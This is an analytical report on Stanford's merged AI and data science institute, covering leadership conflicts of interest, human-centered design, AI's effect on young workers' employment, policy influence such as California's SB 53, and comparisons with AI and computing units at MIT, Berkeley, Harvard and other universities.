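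Stanford's conflict-of-interest rules also apply to the institute's leaders. Professors must disclose relevant outside interests every year and may spend up to 13 days a quarter on consulting. Those working full time can't have significant management duties at an outside company, so a professor who wants to run one normally takes leave. Li was on leave for part of the time she was building World Labs, which develops AI models of three-dimensional worlds. HAI still counted her as a co-director, and its list of press coverage includes a June 2025 podcast that introduced her as both co-director of HAI and founder of World Labs.

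Neither of Stanford's two main accounts of the merger mentions World Labs. Yet Li advises the university's president on partnerships and student careers, and her advice on both could benefit an AI company. World Labs may want to hire Stanford's students, and its research is close to that of Yamins's group, the heaviest known user of Marlowe. No detailed published criticism of this arrangement has been found, and there is no sign that Li has acted improperly. Her university roles are advisory, which limits the risk. Stanford could limit it further by announcing which decisions she will stay out of.

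Other leaders have outside interests too. Hennessy, whose council is meant to help the institute find money, became chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2018 and still held the post in 2025. Liang co-founded two companies, Together AI and Simile AI, according to the biography for the conference talk *Marin* (Liang, 2026). Together AI sells computing for running open models, so it stands to gain if more developers release their models' weights. This interest is easy to overlook because it fits the institute's own pledge.

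## Education, jobs and public policy

Landay says that how people build AI, rather than its purpose, makes it human-centered. In McKinsey's *The case for human-centered AI*, he warned that a team that starts from the technology can do little good even in a worthy field such as health or education. The merged institute's official mission includes educational transformation and societal impact, and Landay's plans for both draw on this idea.

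### Designing for users, communities and society

Landay wants every team to design for users, the community and society at once, and he gives a method for each in the abstract of his talk *"AI for Good" Isn't Good Enough*. For users, designers study their needs and abilities and test successive versions with them. For the community, designers involve other people the system affects, starting in the early stages. For society, they forecast what the system could do on a large scale and try to limit the harm throughout the project.

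He argues that AI has more side effects than earlier software and that problems cost less to fix early. He told McKinsey that some companies discovered only after release that their computer vision systems could not recognise Black women, a fault that was fairly easy to fix. He also thinks separate safety teams rarely have the standing to stop a nearly finished product, so he would put social scientists and ethicists on the product team from the start.

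Suppose a school district wants an AI tutor for 12-year-olds learning mathematics. The users are the pupils and the teachers who assign the work. Designers would watch where pupils get stuck and test whether the tutor's hints help. They would also need to test the pupils a week later without the tutor, because children may like a tutor that gives away the answers but learn nothing from it.

The community includes parents, who may object to the records the system keeps on their children, and classmates, who may lose group work if everyone practises alone at a screen. Tests with individual pupils probably wouldn't detect that loss. In *Stanford researchers weigh AI applications in education, science* (Marwaha, 2026), Gregory Wilson of Stanford's AI Tinkery, where students experiment with AI, says that relationships are what motivate students to learn.

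To judge the tutor's effect on society, its designers have to imagine most schools using it. Suppose 60 of every 100 pupils have a computer and a quiet room at home and gain 10 points on a test, while the other 40 gain nothing. The average gain of 6 points makes the tutor look like a success, but the gap between the two groups has grown by 10 points. To narrow the gap, the district could open a computer room after school or use the tutor only in lessons. It would have to keep measuring the gap after launch, since each update to the tutor could change the result.

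Landay gives no rule for cases where the levels conflict, for example when a tutor helps most pupils but widens the gap. In a talk at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, he said, "We're in the really early days of finding the right design processes" (MBZUAI, *Reimagining AI design for a more human-centered future*, 2025). He advised starting by talking to people beyond the direct users.

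### Can the idea rule a project out?

Landay's usual example of human-centered design is the self-driving car, whose designers should consider the driver, then cyclists and pedestrians, and finally the whole city. According to Stanford HAI's *How Do We Design and Develop Human-Centered AI?* (2022), he cited a Texas study which predicted that such cars would worsen congestion because people would move farther from work. He asked whether the money should go to public transport instead. Landay (2025) put the same question to Stanford students in lecture slides.

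But Landay only raises the question, and does not say how much congestion, or how certain a forecast, should stop a project. For the school district, stopping would mean spending the money on human tutors instead. A team of AI researchers with an AI grant has little reason to recommend that, even if the evidence favours it, so someone outside the team would need the power to reject the project.

HAI has used a similar procedure since 2020, when it began using Stanford's Ethics and Society Review for its grants. Applicants describe the harm their project could do to society or to particular groups, and how they would reduce it. A panel of professors from different fields reads the statement and can ask for changes, and the researchers get no money until the review is complete. The review fills a gap, because a university's ordinary ethics board mainly considers risks to the people who take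 part in a study.

In a small survey after the first year, 58% of researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project. That is a good result for a short process, but the panel mainly asks for better plans, so it is more likely to improve a project than to stop it. The review also takes place before the work begins, whereas Landay wants teams to consider social effects until the system goes out of use.

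Landay told McKinsey that the only criterion for HAI's internal grants was whether a project brought together people from different schools or departments. He was presumably simplifying, but it is much easier to check whether a team is mixed than whether its work benefits society. He did not mention the ethics review when he explained the merger to Stanford HAI.

### Education: a partner more than a leader

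Landay expects AI to improve education a great deal after about five difficult years. He told McKinsey that personal AI tutors will learn where each student struggles and what motivates them. His Smart Primer project teaches children through stories that move forward only when the reader completes a learning activity.

Landay said the merged institute would work closely with the Stanford Accelerator for Learning, the university's initiative for research on learning in schools, universities and adult education. The two want to find out how people will learn with AI and how teachers should assess them. Landay named no joint project, budget or date. Coteach.ai, the tool for adapting mathematics lessons, is the clearest result of the partnership so far, but it predates the merger.

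The institute's own teaching is mostly for people outside Stanford's degree programs. In 2024–25, Stanford HAI taught nearly 100 school students from 11 countries in its AI4ALL program, and more than 1,200 business leaders took its online course on generative AI. It also ran a first two-day workshop for 32 people from charities and education. In 2026, the merged institute invited applications for an autumn group in its social-sector program, according to Stanford HAI. This continues HAI's earlier work. Stanford has not announced a major new course or degree as a result of the merger.

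The largest changes for Stanford's own students are coming from elsewhere in the university. Starting in the winter quarter of 2027, departments can apply for a share of the provost's $10 million to redesign their majors. The grants last one or two years and follow smaller ones for individual courses, according to Stanford Report. Departments must also decide when to exclude AI and what students should be able to do without it.

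Writing courses are an obvious case because AI now writes well. Daniel Schwartz, the Accelerator's faculty director, says in *$10 million grant set to aid curriculum changes amid AI rise* (Weiner, 2026) that departments need to decide how students can still get the benefits of learning to write. Jay Hamilton, the vice provost who leads the effort, compares working without AI to "building a muscle" and thinks students who write well themselves will be better at editing what AI produces.

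The merged institute has only indirect links to this initiative, through the Accelerator and Michele Elam. It has no reported role in the campus-wide AI tools. University IT announced in June 2026 that all faculty, students and staff would get free access to ChatGPT Edu, Gemini Enterprise and Claude through the summer of 2027. Schmidt reported that about 1,800 faculty and 15,000 students had used them by late November. A university advisory committee had supported access for everyone because some students could not afford the tools. Many research groups were already buying their own.

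Some professors worry that the deals will make students dependent on AI. One computer scientist told Schmidt that a university's most important job is to pass on the ability to discover and create new knowledge. Daniel Edelstein, who directs a first-year program in civic and liberal education, replied that students will use AI whether or not Stanford pays for it. His own program bans technology in class, but a university can give everyone the same tools and still let teachers keep them out of the classroom.

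The tools would be a good test of Landay's method. The number of users shows demand but doesn't measure what students learn or how the tools change seminars. Most of Stanford's students now use the tools, so the merged institute could study these effects on its own campus.

### Young workers and the payroll study

The institute's research on jobs is much further along. Brynjolfsson's Digital Economy Lab, which was part of HAI before the merger, has used payroll records to study whether AI is making it harder for young people to find work. The best-known paper from this research is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, first published in August 2025 and revised several times since.

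The data come from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. The researchers include only firms with five continuous years of records, so that they don't mistake ADP gaining or losing customers for a change in employment. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's public *Canaries Dashboard*, its version of the data covers 25,000 firms. In November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, these firms employed 4.6 million people with known occupations, about 340,000 of whom were aged 22 to 25.

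The researchers score more than 730 occupations on how much a language model could help with their tasks, then sort them into five groups. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, and home health aides are near the bottom. The score describes the occupation, so it does not show whether a particular employer uses AI.

The latest results run to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% since November 2022 in the two most exposed groups and grown by about 10% in the other three, according to Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. Setting employment in November 2022 at 1 for both sets of occupations gives:

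0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Young people's employment in exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in other occupations, up from a gap of 15% a year earlier. About half of the gap reflects growth in other occupations. The decline came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, with little change in how many left, so the figure does not mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no widespread job losses across the economy.

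Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where AI users mostly hand over whole tasks rather than work with the AI. The lab classified occupations using data on how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Young people's employment also fell in work that relies on knowledge a person can learn from textbooks or written procedures, while experienced workers gained in jobs that depend on practice. Both patterns are consistent with AI replacing the simpler work that firms used to give beginners.

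### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues call their results descriptive, and the main alternative explanation is higher interest rates. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates hit technology companies hard, many of which had overhired during the pandemic. *What is really happening to jobs?*, by economists at SIEPR, another Stanford institute, cites two papers which found that hiring in exposed occupations started falling after rates began to rise but before ChatGPT's release. It adds that the AI models of 2022 were too weak to be a likely cause.

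One answer is to compare workers inside the same firm. Suppose a struggling company employs 10% fewer young people than before in its least exposed jobs and 25% fewer in its most exposed ones. The firm's general troubles can explain the first figure, so the researchers count only the extra decline:

1 − (0.75 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 17%

Using this approach, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in November 2025 a relative decline of 16%. The approach removes any shock that affects all of a firm's jobs equally, but not one that leads the firm to cut programmers first. When the lab later added more controls, it found a statistically significant decline only from 2024 and accepted that other causes probably explained the earlier fall. In August 2026 the researchers also reported that, after they improved their data processing, the within-firm estimates still showed a relative decline but depended more on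 the exact method. That sensitivity weakens what had been their best reply to critics.

The researchers' better evidence now is that the gap kept growing through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. The gap also remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. "Whatever it is," Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026), "it's not going away." But the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

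Official figures on recent graduates are more reassuring. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. They found the same for people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. This result and the payroll study's can both be true, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a shop is still employed but is missing from the exposed occupations. However, the survey result makes a general jobs crisis among graduates unlikely.

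AI has probably reduced hiring of beginners in some occupations since 2024, but nobody has shown how much of the 19% it caused. The lab now updates its main results every month, which will help show whether the gap lasts.

### What data science could add

SDS's specialists in causal inference could help with the question of cause. To treat the whole gap as AI's effect, one has to assume that without AI, young people's employment would have grown equally fast in both sets of occupations. If interest rates alone would have cut it by 5% in the exposed ones, the calculation changes:

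1 − (0.89 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 6%

AI's effect would then be a decline of about 6% instead of 19%. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, but statisticians can construct a better comparison. One method, synthetic control, combines occupations less exposed to AI in proportions chosen so that their combined past employment matches that of, for example, software developers. If the two match for many years before 2022, including periods when interest rates rose, a later divergence is better evidence that AI had an effect. Imbens has worked on such methods.

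Another approach is to compare firms that adopted AI at different times. SIEPR cites a study in which firms that adopted AI increased employment by 10% within two years, but that does not prove that AI created the jobs, because successful firms may be more likely to buy AI. The best evidence would come from a company that introduced an AI tool in randomly chosen offices first, so that researchers could compare how many beginners each office hired. The merged institute's corporate members would be natural partners for such an experiment.

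None of this work required a merger. HAI senior fellows such as the economist Susan Athey already had expertise in causal inference, and Brynjolfsson could have worked with SDS's statisticians before May 2026. The August revision has the same three authors as the earlier version, and none of them lists a post at SDS.

### The AI Index and policy training

HAI's most widely read publication is the AI Index. The latest edition came out in April 2026, a few weeks before Stanford announced the merger, and drew attention for finding that AI experts are more optimistic about the technology than the public is. The 2025 edition was downloaded more than 114,000 times by September 2025 and appeared in 440 news stories in its first week. These figures measure the Index's reach but not its effect on decisions. Its main value is probably that it gives legislators, journalists and researchers the same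 data to argue from.

The institute also manages the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years. The third report, published in autumn 2026, describes AI as having advanced faster than expected and faster than efforts to govern it.

HAI's Congressional Boot Camp on AI trains congressional staff. Its fifth session, in 2025, brought together 25 staff members and 43 faculty and scholars. HAI also trained 44 California state staff at a separate event. Because staff write much of the text of bills, training even a few of them could influence legislation, though attendance alone isn't evidence that it has.

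HAI placed eight students in Washington through its student fellowships in the summer of 2025. One of them, Alberto Tono, drafted bills for Senator Todd Young. HAI does not say in its account whether any became law.

### Influence in California

The best evidence of influence comes from California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Li had publicly opposed the bill. Newsom then sought advice from a group of experts led by Li, Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Researchers from HAI and its Center for Research on Foundation Models helped write the group's report, published in June 2025.

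The group recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect reports of serious incidents, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, then revised his new bill, SB 53, to follow these recommendations. Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

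HAI describes the report as a "reference point" in the debates that led to the law. This is fair, since the law came after the recommendations and resembles them. But HAI shared the credit with two other institutions, and legislators did not adopt everything. The group also favoured having outsiders check companies' safety claims, but SB 53 does not require independent audits. Wiener and others had wanted regulation before the group existed, so the group's main contribution was to help settle what kind of law the governor would accept.

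The law professor Daniel Ho and his colleagues at Stanford's RegLab, which is affiliated with HAI, built an AI system that searches legal codes for outdated requirements. San Francisco used it to find reports that the law required its departments to write, and the city attorney then proposed dropping or simplifying many of them.

All of this happened before the merger. Since then, the institute has added Deb Raji, who is studying who should be responsible when AI causes harm. Data scientists from SDS could strengthen such work by measuring the effects of laws like SB 53, such as whether companies report more incidents once they are required to.

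### Partners in other countries

Landay also wants people outside the West to help decide what human-centered AI means. He told Stanford HAI that the institute should avoid "exporting a Silicon Valley worldview." He said it has started some collaborations with universities in Asia, the Middle East and Europe and is discussing others, but he didn't name the partners or give any terms.

HAI's earlier activities suggest some candidates. In May 2025, it held a workshop on AI and cultural values with AI Singapore, that country's national AI program. That month, Landay also gave his talk in Abu Dhabi. His host, Elizabeth Churchill, has worked with him for years and leads the human–computer interaction department that MBZUAI opened in 2024. She told the university that part of its investment goes towards collaborations with universities like Stanford. Neither Stanford nor MBZUAI has announced a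 formal partnership.

HAI's work abroad has also included courses for executives and meetings with political leaders, which mostly bring Stanford's ideas to other countries. By Landay's standard, a partnership should let people there influence the research from the start. For the AI tutor, that would mean asking teachers and parents in Singapore or Abu Dhabi what they want from it before Stanford designs it. It would also mean deciding whose views represent the community, which is harder in places where people can't freely criticise the government that funds the university.

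## How other universities have organised AI and data science

Landay told Stanford Report that the merged institute is "a new model for how a university organizes AI and data science". He told Stanford HAI that no other university has Stanford's "combination of breadth and depth" in those two fields and the disciplines they touch, from medicine and law to the arts. He gave no measure for either claim, but other universities publish enough about their own arrangements for a rough test of both.

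### Colleges at MIT and Berkeley

In October 2018 MIT (2018) announced a $1 billion commitment to a new college of computing and called it the university's most profound restructuring since the early 1950s. The college is named after the financier Stephen Schwarzman, who gave $350 million, according to Campus Technology's *New MIT College of Computing to Boost AI Research Across the Institution* (2018). MIT planned to open it in September 2019, according to The Verge Today's *MIT college of computing AI interdisciplinary research* (2018).

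The commitment included a building and 50 new faculty posts. According to the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Faculty Openings*, 25 are in the college, and it shares the other 25 with departments across MIT. By mid-2026, 20 shared professors had arrived, according to the college's *Shared Faculty*.

The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing does not fully control its professors, because its core faculty belong to the department of electrical engineering and computer science, which reports to both the college and the School of Engineering. Shared professors can hold their college post either in that department or in the Institute for Data, Systems, and Society, according to the college's *New & Incoming Faculty*. MIT therefore had AI and data science in one college well before Stanford's merger.

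MIT's main research computers belong to a central office, not to the college. The office offers every MIT researcher free use of a cluster with 728 GPUs, according to MIT ORCD's *Faculty Quick-Start Guide* (2026). Stanford's Marlowe and its general-purpose Sherlock cluster together have more than 1,200, which is a fairer comparison than Marlowe's 248 alone. MIT also runs Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre whose newest machine has more than 600 GPUs, according to Digital Watch's *Lincoln Lab launches most powerful AI supercomputer at US university*. It also supports some campus research.

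The University of California's governing board approved Berkeley's College of Computing, Data Science, and Society in May 2023. It was Berkeley's first new college in 50 years, according to Piedmont Exedra's *UC Regents create first new college at UC Berkeley in 50 years* (2023). Lake County News reported at the time that colleges at Berkeley can hire their own faculty and award degrees. The new college teaches data science, computer science, statistics and computational biology, and runs some programs jointly with the College of Engineering and UC San Francisco.

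Berkeley wanted the college mainly because of student demand for these subjects. By the time of the vote, it had raised about $330 million in gifts for a building and private money for 14 faculty posts, according to Government Technology, and it said it needed no new state funds. No count of the college's GPUs has been found.

The power to hire affects which subjects a university covers. If Berkeley's dean wants a specialist in testing AI systems, the college can advertise the job. At Stanford, Landay has to find a department that wants the same person, and the department may prefer someone closer to its traditional subject.

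### Harvard's Kempner Institute

Harvard chose a narrower subject. In December 2021, it launched the Kempner Institute for the Study of Natural and Artificial Intelligence to look for principles common to brains and AI systems. Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, gave $500 million, according to Harvard SEAS's *New University-wide institute to integrate natural, artificial intelligence*.

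Harvard's Kempner Institute receives its $500 million over 15 years, according to Harvard Magazine's *Chan Zuckerberg Commits $500 Million to Harvard Neuroscience and AI Institute*, whereas an ordinary endowment would pay out indefinitely. That averages about $33 million a year, close to HAI's entire 2025 income of $36.2 million. HAI had to fund policy, teaching and grants in every school, while the Kempner concentrates on one scientific question.

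The gift supports ten new professors, each of whom also needs an appointment in one of Harvard's schools. Qianqian Wang, for example, was due to join both the institute and the engineering school in fall 2026, according to Harvard Gazette's *Qianqian Wang, an expert in computer vision, to join Kempner Institute, SEAS*. The Kempner also appoints existing Harvard professors as associates for three years. Like Stanford's institute, it depends on schools for professorships and degrees, but a department is more likely to agree to a hire when someone else funds it.

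The Kempner's computers are its greatest advantage over Stanford's institute. Its cluster grew from 144 GPUs in spring 2023 to 1,144 in 2026, according to the Kempner Institute's *Kempner AI Cluster*. These include 384 H100s, the chip that Marlowe uses, and 424 H200s, which calculate about as fast but have more memory. The other 336 are older or less powerful. Without them, the Kempner has 808 GPUs, a little over three times Marlowe's 248.

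The institute's own figure for the cluster's peak speed, 1.79 exaflops (1.79 billion billion operations a second), makes the gap look larger. At the speed used for Marlowe's chips earlier, about 990 trillion operations a second, the 808 best chips would reach only 0.8 exaflops:

808 × 990 trillion ≈ 0.8 billion billion

The weaker chips could not supply the rest. The official figure probably uses NVIDIA's doubled rating, which applies to calculations where the chip can skip zeros. Ordinary training rarely benefits from this. By the same rating, Marlowe would reach about 0.5 exaflops.

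A larger cluster also makes big projects less disruptive. John (2026) reports in *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard* that one project can now use nearly all the H200s while smaller ones continue on the other 720 GPUs. When Yamins's team trained its large model on Marlowe, everyone else at Stanford had at most 56 GPUs.

But far fewer people can use the Kempner's machine. Kempner Institute (2024) set out the rules for the 2024–25 academic year, the latest version found. The directors, the institute's own investigators and associates who had helped pay for the cluster got 70% of its capacity. Graduate fellows got 12%, research fellows 11%, other associates 6% and undergraduates 1%. The software balances these shares over several months, so a lab that has used more than its share waits longer. A professor who contributes at least $300,000 gets a larger share.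 For instance, someone who pays 5% of the cost of 144 new GPUs gets the equivalent of about seven of them on average, but can't jump the queue.

Other Harvard professors can compete for up to 64 GPUs for 30 days, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Kempner Institute announces 2026 Accelerator Awards request for proposals*. That is 46,080 GPU-hours, about nine times the free allowance for a new group on Marlowe. But the research must fit the Kempner's mission, while Marlowe is open to any field.

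The Kempner also has a binding rule on openness, which Landay has only promised. Under the same guidelines, researchers who use the cluster must make their code, data and other results freely available for academic use by the time they publish. Teams with large reservations must also release their models' weights. Researchers whose data can't be fully public need approval before they start, a provision that would suit Stanford's medical projects. Professors must send in a yearly report with links to their papers, code and data.

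### The four arrangements compared

| | Founded | Money | Professors and degrees | GPUs and who may use them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT's college | Announced 2018, planned opening 2019 | $1 billion commitment | 50 new posts, half shared with departments; offers degree programs | 728, run by a central office and free to all MIT researchers |
| Berkeley's college | 2023 | About $330 million in gifts for a building, plus 14 privately funded posts | Can hire its own faculty and award degrees | No published count found |
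| Harvard's Kempner Institute | 2021 | $500 million over 15 years | Ten new posts, held jointly with schools; no degrees of its own | 1,144, mainly for its own members |
| Stanford's merged institute | 2026, from bodies founded in 2018 and 2019 | HAI alone had $36.2 million in income in 2025 | Recruits with departments; no degrees | 248, open to professors in all seven schools |

The sums cover different things. MIT's $1 billion includes a building and permanent posts, while the Stanford figure is a single year's income and excludes SDS. MIT and Harvard both started with large commitments to new posts or computers, but Stanford has announced no comparable sum for the merger.

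### Other mergers in 2025 and 2026

Several universities reorganised the same fields at about the same time as Stanford. The University of Wisconsin–Madison turned its computer science, statistics and information departments into a College of Computing & Artificial Intelligence on 1 July 2026, according to the university's *The future is now* (2026). The University of Texas at Austin planned to combine a similar group of fields in a new School of Computing that fall, according to The Alcalde's *UT’s New School of Computing Brings Together Computer, Data, and Information Sciences* (2026).

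Notre Dame's reorganisation is the closest to Stanford's. Less than three months after Stanford's announcement, Notre Dame put its data institute, its scientific AI initiative and several labs under one structure, led by the computer scientist Nitesh Chawla. It is also moving research software engineers and data scientists from two other units into a new team that will support projects across the university. The university's *Notre Dame launches Data, AI, and Computing Initiative* attributes the change to the speed at which people are adopting AI and the need to prepare students for it. The initiative is also considering new courses and degree programs, but it is too new to have results.

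The merger at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill is better documented, partly because a news outlet obtained internal emails. On 1 July 2026 the university combined its School of Information and Library Science with its School of Data Science and Society, which had opened only in 2022. All degree programs survived, according to UNC-Chapel Hill's *Collaboration is key for Carolina’s newest school* (2026). According to The EDU Ledger's *UNC Merges Information and Data Science Schools, Names New AI Vice Provost*, administrators wrote that "long-term possibilities" rather than budget constraints had led to the merger. They also cited the effects of generative AI.

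The emails suggest more ordinary reasons. In one, the library school's dean, Jeffrey Bardzell, described both schools as very small and said his own had "shown signs of losing steam", according to a story by The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, that INDY Week carried. In another, he complained of low enrolment and disinvestment by the university's leaders. Some months earlier, volunteers had listened to the library school's pitch to donors. One wrote, "Why are you separate schools?", and another advised merging. The university did not answer when The Assembly asked whether this had influenced the decision.

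The North Carolina case makes fundraising a more plausible motive for Stanford's merger too, though it is only indirect evidence.

Many professors and students at North Carolina learned of the plan only shortly before the public announcement in October 2025. Abigail Allred, who led the library school's student association, told The Assembly that the faculty "did not know at all". Students asked what the merger would mean for those who object to AI on ethical grounds. Some people resented that the announcement barely mentioned libraries, and the university later left "library" out of the new school's name, according to The Assembly's *UNC-CH Drops Library From Merged School’s Name*.

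An earlier plan to join the library school with computer science and statistics failed in 2020, when the library school's faculty withdrew late in the process. Gary Marchionini, the school's dean at the time, recalled that the fields judged professors by very different standards, since his school employed storytellers and archivists as well as technical researchers. The statistics department also wanted to know whether graduate students would be funded by their advisers' grants or by teaching jobs. In 2025 administrators left computer science and statistics out because they wanted to finish the merger quickly.

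Stanford avoided these disputes because its professors and students stayed in their departments. That probably made its merger much easier, and may be why there was no public fight over it. The merger therefore did not settle any of the questions that divided North Carolina's faculty in 2020.

North Carolina's new school is five months old, too new to judge by its enrolment or research. To mark its opening, the university published examples of professors from the two merged schools working together, such as joint appointments and a health informatics program. All of these began before the merger, so they don't show that merging the schools increased collaboration, and Stanford's case for its own merger has the same weakness.

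### How new is Stanford's model?

Most parts of the merged Stanford institute already existed elsewhere. Penn State's Institute for Computational and Data Sciences (ICDS) supports AI research across the university and provides a supercomputer, Roar. In October 2026 it announced 26 "co-hires", professors it recruits jointly with other parts of the university, in addition to the more than 30 it already had (McIlwain, 2026, *ICDS announces 26 co-hires in support of AI initiatives*). Stanford Data Science recruited its junior professors in a similar way. An institute without departments can therefore have considerable influence on hiring if it has money and willing partners.

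Some universities have made smaller changes that also bring AI and data science together. The University of Rochester added "Artificial Intelligence" to the name of its data science institute in January 2025 to reflect expertise it already had. In December 2025, the University of Pittsburgh announced a joint hub for AI and data science that builds on a data science initiative from 2023, according to the university's *AI and Data Science*.

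Landay's large research teams have a precedent too. When Harvard announced the Kempner in 2021, its two directors promised professional engineers, project management and computing on a scale that single labs could not afford. One of them, Sham Kakade, said the work would not be "just individual labs pursuing their own ideas". Landay's teams would cover many more subjects and include designers, but the Kempner had a large gift to fund its version from the start.

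The merged institute is unusual mainly in how much it puts under one director. Landay is responsible for research grants, fellowships, training for legislators, the AI Index and a large program for companies, and he shares responsibility for managing Marlowe. None of the other organisations compared here appears to have the same mix.

The claim about breadth and depth is harder to test, but Stanford clearly has more of the fields on Landay's list than two of its rivals. MIT has no medical or law school, and Berkeley has no medical school of its own. Harvard matches Stanford's breadth, with schools of medicine, law, business and engineering and large humanities departments. The Kempner is ahead of Marlowe in computing for AI research. Stanford may still have the stronger AI researchers, but Landay offered no evidence of that, and the number of professors connected with an institute wouldn't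 show it.

Harvard has also kept its organisations apart. Its data science initiative began in 2017 and was still running alongside the Kempner Institute in 2025, when it started seven projects with Amazon Web Services, according to the Harvard Data Science Initiative's *Harvard Data Science Institute (HDSI)*. Harvard's example shows that a university can build a strong AI institute without merging it with data science, though it doesn't prove that separation works better.

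### What an institute without departments can't do

The three departments in Wisconsin's new college had worked together since 2019 in a school within the College of Letters & Science. They created a data science major that is now the second-largest on campus. Stanford's institute can't create a major of its own, so the subject Landay considers most urgent could remain optional for most undergraduates unless their departments require it.

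The institute also needs a department's agreement to hire professors whose work falls between fields. MIT addressed this by funding 25 posts that the college and departments share. Stanford could do something similar if donors paid for it, but it has not announced any shared posts since the merger.
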